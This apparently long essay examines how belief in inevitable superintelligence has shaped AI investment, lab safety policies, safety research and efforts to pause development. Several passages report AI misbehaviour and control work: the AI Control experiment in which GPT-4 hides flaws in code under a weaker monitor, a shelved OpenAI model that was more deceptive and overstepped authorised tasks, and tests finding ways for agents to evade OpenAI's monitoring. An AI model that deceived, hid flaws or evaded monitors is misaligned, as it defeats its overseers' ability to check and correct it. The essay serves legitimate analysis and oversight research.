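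The standard example of success is Moore's law, which van Lente later examined with his colleague Arie Rip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. No law of physics requires either rate, but the industry organised itself around the prediction:

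1. Computer makers and software companies designed products for chips that didn't exist yet.
2. Chipmakers built factories to supply them. In 1987 the US government, worried about Japanese competition, joined 14 companies in paying for a research consortium called Sematech.
3. From the early 1990s the industry published roadmaps, which listed the equipment and materials that each future generation of chips would need and the year they had to be ready.
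4. Every chipmaker expected to lose customers if it fell behind the roadmap, so each had a reason to keep spending because the others would.

When the roadmaps allowed three years between chip generations, companies tried to beat that pace and cut the gap to about two years. Moore said in the 1990s that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Moore's law only partly meets Biggs's standard for a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the industry had expected a doubling every four years, suppliers would have planned for that, and chips would probably have improved more slowly. But chipmakers knew that their own work kept the trend going, which makes Moore's law more like a convention such as driving on the left.

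A shared expectation helped thousands of engineers work to the same timetable, but it couldn't remove physical and financial obstacles. From about 2005, engineers could no longer make chips run much faster without overheating them. Intel delivered one generation about three years late. More than 20 companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and three can now.

Sometimes the money produces very little. One of van Lente's cases was the worldwide race for high-definition television. Japan and Europe each spent heavily on their own analogue systems, partly to keep the other from setting the standard, and then digital television made both obsolete.

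### The same steps with superintelligence

The most direct evidence that belief in inevitability led someone to build AI is an email Altman sent to Elon Musk in May 2015, which became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost definitely not. "If it's going to happen anyway," he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December.

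Google would have kept developing AI without OpenAI, so the email doesn't show that the belief made superintelligence certain. Altman may also have wanted to build AI anyway and found a reason that suited him. Still, the release of ChatGPT pushed Google and others to move faster. If OpenAI's founders had thought AI could be stopped, the race would probably have started later.

Foundation Capital describes a cycle in which a bigger story attracts larger investments. The money buys computing power and talent, which improve the product and make the story more believable. As a venture firm, Foundation Capital is well placed to know how investors think, but it also makes money from such stories. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) points out in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI was a stated aim of both Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in 2023 and the $40 billion round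 that SoftBank led in 2025.

These deals show that OpenAI offered investors the prospect of AGI, but they might have invested without it because OpenAI also had a fast-growing product. Safe Superintelligence is better evidence that belief in superintelligence attracts investment, because it raised $3 billion with nothing to sell. Amazon, however, has the largest capital budget and justifies it to investors without using the term "AGI". Belief in superintelligence therefore explains the funding of some start-ups well, but the spending of the largest companies much less well.

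A company can also sustain a promise more easily when nobody can tell whether it has been kept. OpenAI's 2019 agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights that could change once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the two companies later defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Foundation Capital thinks this made AGI an awkward word for OpenAI. No contract depended on "superintelligence," and the term had no upper limit, so OpenAI could use it to justify investment indefinitely.

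Rising investment can also make earlier investments look wise for a while. New investors push up the price, earlier ones profit on paper, and their success attracts more. Charles Ponzi, who promised a 50% return in 45 days on international postal coupons, paid his early investors with later investors' money. Biggs treats such bubbles as a special case, because the belief in high returns comes true for a time and then proves false when the bubble collapses. Each funding round at a higher valuation also makes the previous investors in OpenAI and Anthropic look clever. Unlike Ponzi, who never tried to trade the coupons, the labs have customers who pay them tens of billions of dollars a year. A crash might slow the technology without ending it, just as Amazon and Google thrived after the dot-com crash.

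There is less evidence that calling superintelligence inevitable helps companies recruit. O'Sullivan argues that researchers join the companies where they think the future is being built, which leaves fewer people to work on other kinds of AI. That is plausible, but these companies also offer the highest pay and the most computing power, and nobody has measured how much the claim of inevitability adds to their appeal. Sutskever did leave OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence, which suggests that the goal matters to some leading researchers.

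Governments have helped. The AI Now Institute calls the US government the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump. In January 2025 Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest $500 billion in data centres, although the companies were to raise the money. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a comparison by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. Bareis and Katzenbach found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, then called for national leadership to deal with it. They argue that this creates a lock-in, because investments require returns and governments come under pressure to keep their promises.

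Their study concerns AI in general and predates ChatGPT, so it offers little evidence about superintelligence, which China's main AI plan still doesn't mention. They also analysed what governments wrote rather than why they spent money. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who find similar assumptions in more recent policies, concede that they can't tell how such ideas reach policymakers. A government might support AI for jobs or military strength even if nobody had told it that AI was inevitable.

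Government money and fear of a rival don't guarantee results. In the 1980s the Reagan administration, anxious about Japan, spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was supposed to bring broad advances in machine intelligence. The AI Now Institute notes that it failed by its own standards. The computers of the time weren't good enough.

The current boom has created much larger obligations, but the companies have promised to pay for computing power, not to build superintelligence with it. The Moore's Law roadmaps specified exactly what chipmakers should build next, but no comparable document binds the AI labs.

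### Who gains from talk of inevitability

Critics of the industry often claim all at once that talk of superintelligence concentrates power, that it distracts from present harms, and that the technology will not work as promised. Each claim needs its own evidence, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others.

O'Sullivan argues that AI leaders make themselves indispensable by warning of a catastrophe and then offering to prevent it. When they say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". The AI Now Institute worries that if AGI is believed to be about to transform everything, people will see engineers as the experts on hospitals and schools, and nurses and parents will have to fight for a say.

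Belsunces Gonçalves calls the phenomenon "deep hype". Ordinary hype tends to end when a product disappoints, but deep hype lasts longer because its promises are too grand and too far in the future to check now. He sees the warnings as part of the same sales effort. One of his examples is Worldcoin, another Altman venture, which offers an identity and finance system for a world transformed by the technology OpenAI is developing.

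O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and Altman was back within days. A structure meant to put humanity's interests above investors' failed its first serious test. But Microsoft's leverage came from its money and its computers. The cost of advanced chips would concentrate this industry even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence, so talk of superintelligence may strengthen the companies' position without having created it.

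Some of the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence also fit this account badly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute sells no AI and wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, a ban that would ruin the AI companies' plans. Like any non-profit, it depends on donors who share its concerns, but that gives it a very different interest from a lab's shareholders.

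Oldenburg and Papyshev nonetheless describe the institute as fatalistic. They analysed three manifestos: one from the institute, one from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harm to marginalised people. They conclude that all three treat the future as fixed unless readers adopt the recommended remedy. That stretches the word "fatalistic", because a person who predicts disaster unless governments act believes that governments have a choice, and this belief contradicts the claim of inevitability.

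The AI Now Institute has a stronger response: sincere people can help the companies without meaning to. It says the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Altman's history lends this some support, since he praised Bostrom's book about the dangers and then helped start a lab. However, his email argued for building AI because somebody else would build it anyway, not because it was dangerous.

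### Whether it distracts from present harms

O'Sullivan contrasts imagined machine gods with real warehouse workers, whose movements are dictated by software, and with content moderators who watch traumatic material all day for low pay. He says governments increasingly focus on hypothetical future systems. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) similarly separates observable risks, such as lost jobs and biased systems, from speculative ones.

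The strongest examples are of people using future AI to excuse present harm. The AI Now Institute cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who argued that humans aren't set up to coordinate on climate change, so it makes sense to build data centres and let AI solve the problem. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, fears that governments will have cut education, clean energy and climate monitoring to make way for a technology that might not arrive on time. The damage from those cuts would remain even after the forecast had proved wrong.

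Experiments have not supported the claim that talk of existential risk distracts the public from present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with some 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in a study published in 2025. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not measure how legislators spend their time, and the evidence on that is mixed. O'Sullivan accepts that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms, and Oldenburg and Papyshev report that Britain's AI Security Institute works on both kinds of risk.

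### Whether the technology will deliver

The critics' most confident claims were about AI's technical limits, and these have held up worst. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote that AGI "is not technically feasible" but called its feasibility controversial elsewhere in the same paper. The AI Now Institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. On 2 December 2025 Donovan described the leading systems as fancy predictive text models that were "bad at math". AI had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

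In a paper dated two days before Donovan's article, El Louadi argued more specifically that AI was improving smoothly with no sign of acceleration, that people had designed every major advance, and that no system had shown sustained self-improvement. The first point is out of date. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed, mostly because AI helps with the research, and OpenAI's prediction-error figures show an even sharper break.

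One piece of El Louadi's evidence was weak from the start. He observed that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending had risen almost fivefold. But the best systems were already scoring near 90%, and the maximum is 100%, so the gains had to shrink even if the systems kept improving as fast as before.

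Parts of this criticism still hold. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, and AI still improves with a great deal of human help. The researchers in the survey may also have been right that scale alone won't be enough, since labs have added new training methods as well as more computing power. But as a prediction about what AI could do, "it's only hype" has so far been poor.

Better AI does not answer the other two objections. If anything, it makes concentrated power more worrying, because a company that controls a machine that outperforms every expert has more power than one that only promises such a machine. A financial motive also doesn't make a forecast false. A firm that sells flood defences may be right that a flood is coming, but its forecasts deserve less weight than river measurements. Lab leaders' predictions likewise deserve less weight than independent tests of AI, though those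 tests have lately given the predictions more support.

### When a warning leads people to prevent the disaster

In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because it changes how people behave. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them and later banned most of them, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. The worst forecasts failed because people took them seriously. It helped that manufacturers could find affordable substitutes, while nobody knows of a substitute for superintelligence that would satisfy the people who want it.

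A warning that works can look like a false alarm. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might have misread the new year's date. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster, because some countries that had done much less also had few problems. Atmospheric scientists can calculate what would have happened to the ozone layer without the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals, but nobody has a comparable model for superintelligence.

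Alarm about a technology can also lead people to build it, as it did when physicists who feared a German atomic bomb urged America to build one. The effect depends largely on whether the audience thinks anyone can stop the technology. People who believe superintelligence is near have a reason to prevent it if they think it is avoidable, but a reason to get there first or give up if they think it is not.

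The reception of *AI 2027* shows how the same forecast can be a reason both to slow down and to keep going. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote it as a warning and hoped to be wrong. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When asked whether the United States might need to pause, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

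## What has the belief done to safety work?

Fear of superintelligence has led some people to help build it. They reasoned that if it was coming anyway, careful people should be among those leading its development. That reasoning has since affected the promises labs make about safety. Labs' safety teams have also changed which research they choose because they expect superintelligence soon.

### Why worried people joined in

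When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they warned that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it badly. They wrote that they couldn't predict when it would come within reach, but that when it did, it would be important to have "a leading research institution" that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI added that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

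In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) gives a reason for building frontier models that doesn't depend on inevitability. It argues that large models behave in ways that small ones don't, so researchers who want to make dangerous models safe need to work on the most capable ones. Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude four months later. People who think holding back is futile can cite this as a strong example, although few outsiders knew what Anthropic was doing, so its rivals had no chance to do the same.

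Anthropic has also argued from inevitability. In a text about its mission, it calls its position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier. The forum user kouteiheika quoted the passage and thought it fitted badly with Anthropic's work for the US Defense Department.

Even if somebody will build superintelligence, the bet makes sense only if the new lab is safer than whoever would otherwise get there first and doesn't make the race much more reckless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing labs would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful newcomer would have a 15% chance. If the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, its arrival lowers the overall risk from 30% to 25%. But if its arrival also makes every lab hurry, and that adds more than five percentage points to the risk, the overall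 risk ends up higher than it would have been without the newcomer.

Those figures assume that somebody is certain to build superintelligence. Suppose instead that the world had a 20% chance of not building it, and the new lab's arrival eliminates that chance. Without the new lab, the risk would have been 80% of 30%, or 24%, which is lower than the 25% with it. The two risks are equal when the chance of not building it is one in six. So starting the lab can increase the risk even when somebody else would very probably build superintelligence anyway.

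The same reasoning has also repeatedly led people to start new labs, which compete with the existing ones. OpenAI's founders didn't want to leave AGI to Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Sutskever later left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. Each group meant to be more careful than the last.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the idea that his company is simply trying to finish first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a safety practice is workable and market pressure pushes rivals to copy it. For example, when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

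Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own within months. The other two labs might have written policies anyway, since governments were asking for them at the time, but theirs broadly resemble Anthropic's. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since required frontier developers to publish such policies.

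Competition hasn't raised safety standards at every company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Its reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans. Mistral objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

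Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but by leading it also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one on safety standards and one to build superintelligence. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence, so having every company meet them sooner does not make up for having every company build it sooner. He also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep part of its influence.

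### The case for leaving

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, no longer accepts the case for building AI carefully from inside the frontier labs. In an open letter published in Transformer in October 2026, he urged researchers he had trained, or whose work built on his, to leave those labs if they truly put safety first (Bengio, 2026). He argued that the companies' safety efforts were not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and that neither America, China nor any company was ready to build the technology safely.

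Bengio also distrusts the judgement of people who love their work, himself included. For years he told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that somebody would find a solution in time, which he now calls motivated reasoning. The same suspicion applies to people whose shares in a lab are worth millions.

Yoshua Bengio grants that employees have access to far more information and resources than outsiders. He also has a stake in the argument, because he wants some of them to join LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design.

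When a cautious researcher resigns, the lab can usually find a replacement, who may be less inclined to object. Employees have more power when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used such a threat to get their chief executive back within days. Employees who wanted a slowdown could do the same, but they lose that power if they resign one at a time.

The following month, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, turned on Anthropic in particular. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the "MisAnthropic Statement", whose signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the center's three charges:

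- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as one of its main advantages.
- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The statement appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed the statement, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The mix of signatories shows wide distrust of Anthropic, but it doesn't show that they agree anyone should slow down.

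On 30 November, Amodei defended Anthropic by arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead to keep to its mission. He called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason is about rivals, so someone who was sure that no rival would go ahead could still agree with the other two.

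He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is reassuring but hard to reconcile with the calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the worst time to leave it to less careful people would be after learning that it is unsafe.

### How rivals entered the rules

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

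The commitment always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. From 2024 it also allowed itself to lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

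On 24 February 2026, Anthropic made the exception the main rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the second, more demanding list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

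Anthropic changed the rule because it expected rivals to behave badly, though it conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". Rivals who read the new policy have less reason to expect Anthropic to hold back, which makes holding back less attractive to them.

Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) also reported that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials finish, companies have released stronger models. Government action had been slow, and some safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, a company would probably need help from national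 security agencies to keep the most capable state hackers from stealing a model.

Ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had written that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

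| | Basic promise | What a rival's conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Don't train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Put strong safeguards in place before releasing high-risk models | OpenAI may adjust its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
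| Anthropic, February 2026 | Carry out the company's own plans, and aim for stricter industry-wide standards | Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it can't yet match |

The reasoning behind these clauses is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one unprotected model, so once a rival has released one, safeguards on a second model prevent much less. But a model that escapes human control is dangerous whatever other labs have released. If two labs each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 10%, and either lab can reduce it by being careful. A rival's recklessness is therefore a poor reason to relax precautions against loss of control, the danger that most worries people about superintelligence.

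Anthropic's promises to delay also don't cover the most likely case, a close race against at least one careless rival. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The promises apply to models that could dramatically speed up AI research, for instance by fitting two years of earlier progress into one. Anthropic will hold back such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor who has or will soon have one is safer than Anthropic. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix containing these promises.

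### Delays that happened anyway

Both companies have since held models back without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

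A business that believed it must never fall behind would have found this very hard to do. But an AI agent that deceives its users is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve it. The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI gave up one release but kept developing the technology, and had told reporters that it began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. According to the headline of Jasper Jackson's article on the decision in Transformer, the choice was right but OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it.

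Anthropic's delay came earlier in the process. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January to allow time to make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

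A six-week delay is modest but not trivial, because at the pace METR measures, the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows by about 30% in that time. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors automatically punish a lab for slowing down.

### Research on a deadline

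Expecting superintelligence soon changes which safety research seems worth doing. In July 2023 OpenAI gave a new "superalignment" team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed people, reported that the team never received its promised share of computing power.

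Other researchers gave up on solving the whole problem in time and looked for ways to manage without a solution. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a powerful model might be working against its users. They had GPT-4 write programs and sometimes try to hide a flaw in them. GPT-3.5, a weaker model that they trusted, rated how suspicious each program looked or rewrote the suspicious parts. People could check only a few programs. The best combinations of these methods caught most of the hidden flaws while keeping much of GPT-4's usefulness. This approach doesn't require understanding the model's mind, but it may fail once the untrusted model is far cleverer than its supervisors.

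The clearest recent example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. On 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team would move away from trying to explain networks completely and concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Its researchers have found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely. They have made more progress in translating a model's internal activity into text, and tools that do this now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses on its working systems. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

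The belief that superintelligence is near explains the 18-month limit better than the change of method. A team that made little progress with one approach and more with another might well have switched even if it had expected to have thirty years.

Whether the change is wise depends on how soon superintelligence is likely to arrive. Suppose a quick project would cut the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points and is sure to finish in time, while a slow project would cut it by ten points but needs ten years. The slow project is better if there is more than a 30% chance that superintelligence is over ten years away. The typical expert on the LEAP panel gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so that expert should choose the slow project. Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's dates should choose the quick one.

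Short safety projects produce tools, such as monitors, that researchers can test on real models now and learn from when they fail. But monitors may catch only the kinds of misbehaviour their designers have thought of. A full account of how a network works might reveal a hidden goal that no test had triggered, and researchers might be able to apply it to later models rather than start again with each one. If superintelligence turns out to be fifteen years away and every lab has chosen 18-month projects, nobody will have done the groundwork for such an account.

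Believers in short timelines reply that if AI is about to speed up research enormously, it could do ten years of slow work in one, provided people can trust what it produces. On that view, better monitors come first because they make the rest possible. But the plan relies most on AI when people would least like to depend on it. Since researchers disagree so much about timelines, it would make sense for some to work on each kind of project, and universities may have to do more of the slow kind.

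In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that technical safety research was unlikely to succeed soon enough, and gave priority instead to persuading governments to halt the most dangerous AI development.

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It described the company's risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, that protection weakens as models improve, which is a good reason to want safeguards soon.

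METR could make this criticism partly because Anthropic's new safety policy, which dropped the promise to pause, also requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research also tested how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began, but it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

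### The size of the safety field

Nobody publishes a full count of the people or money in safety work. The most useful estimate of staff comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, in which Stephen McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated how many people at each did that work. His totals were about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in policy, advocacy and related work, up from his 2022 estimates of 300 and 100.

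The total therefore grew by about 40% a year, roughly as fast as the largest technology companies' capital spending over the same three years, but far more slowly than the labs' computing power. By OpenAI's figures, its computing capacity rose about 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, from roughly 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power.

McAleese's method misses people in organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety, including many academics. It also relies on guesswork about the labs, which rarely say how many of their staff work on safety and can define safety work as they like. Someone who stops a model from insulting customers and someone who looks for hidden goals in models may both count. The estimate is also more than a year old, and the field and the labs have changed a lot since.

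If each of the 600 technical safety researchers worldwide cost between $500,000 and $1 million a year, the total would be $300 million to $600 million. That is roughly 2% to 5% of the $13 billion or so that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on computing for research and development in 2025. Safety's true share of research spending could be higher, because this estimate leaves out computing power used for safety research, or lower, because it leaves out the pay of everyone who makes models more capable and the spending of all the other labs.

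Researchers at Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted papers instead. They used software to sort published research by subject and found that about 2% of AI articles between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. The number of safety papers more than quadrupled over those years. Their method includes academics whom McAleese may miss, but it counts minor and major papers equally and leaves out research the labs don't publish.

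Donations to AI safety have been small by the industry's standards. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) puts the 2023 AI safety grants of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, at about $46 million. Alarm about AI has since brought in larger sums. In October 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to Bengio's LawZero alone, over four times that figure, and he says he has a plan to secure billions more. The government money may arrive over several years, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

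The labs are also moving staff into safety work. Anthropic transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Not all of them will study alignment, but these 100 or more people alone equal about a sixth of McAleese's worldwide total for technical safety research. Moving them also leaves fewer people making models more capable, which hiring new safety researchers would not do.

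The boom may become the largest source of safety money. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and at the price of its share sale, 1% of the company is worth $15 billion. They haven't promised it all to AI safety, but if much of it goes there, the field will have more money than ever, and many of Anthropic's critics will depend on donors whose fortunes came from the company.

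### What insiders blame

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as careful.

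Anthropic employees largely agreed with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one, although he judged the risk from current models to be low. Samuel Marks, who runs another of its safety teams and was writing in a personal capacity, said that the more senior employees of AI companies are, the more worried they are. He said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

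Joe Benton wrote *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* about two weeks after leaving. Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every lab to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He left to inspect labs from outside and was about to join METR. That answers part of the worry about what happens when cautious people resign, provided the labs keep letting inspectors in.

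By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. OpenAI had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports its reply, but METR soon published the gaps it had found in the company's monitoring, which supports Robinson's criticism.

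Ordinary competition could explain much of this. A lab that had never considered whether superintelligence was inevitable would still want to release models before its rivals and be tempted to put off monitoring that slowed its engineers down. Money could also explain the return to military work, since defence contracts pay well.

The belief that someone else will build it anyway matters more when people have to justify what they are doing. It is part of the case for founding OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic gave a prediction about rivals as its reason for dropping its promise to pause alone. Coxon also saw the belief among colleagues. In remarks to Time that Bengio quotes, he described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can.

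He had just quit, so he may have noticed a sense of resignation more than someone who had decided to stay would. Not everyone was resigned, since 1,337 lab employees had asked the US government less than two months earlier to help make a slowdown possible.

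## What has the belief done to attempts to slow development?

The lab employees joined a campaign that outsiders began in 2023. At each stage, opponents have replied that somebody else, usually China, would keep developing AI anyway. No attempt has yet produced a law that limits how fast AI improves, but the heads of the companies building it now say they want to slow down too.

### The 2023 pause letter

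In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The labs were to use the time to agree on safety rules that independent experts would audit. If they refused, the Institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk.

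The letter argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies, and gave human cloning as an example. That didn't persuade the critics. Bill Gates told Reuters he didn't understand who could stop, and he questioned whether every country would agree to. Eric Schmidt opposed a pause because it would "simply benefit China". Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, saw government intervention as the only realistic way to stop every lab, but thought it would be awful innovation policy.

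Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that this was a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because everyone loses if anyone's AI escapes control. This argument persuades only people who think the danger is high.

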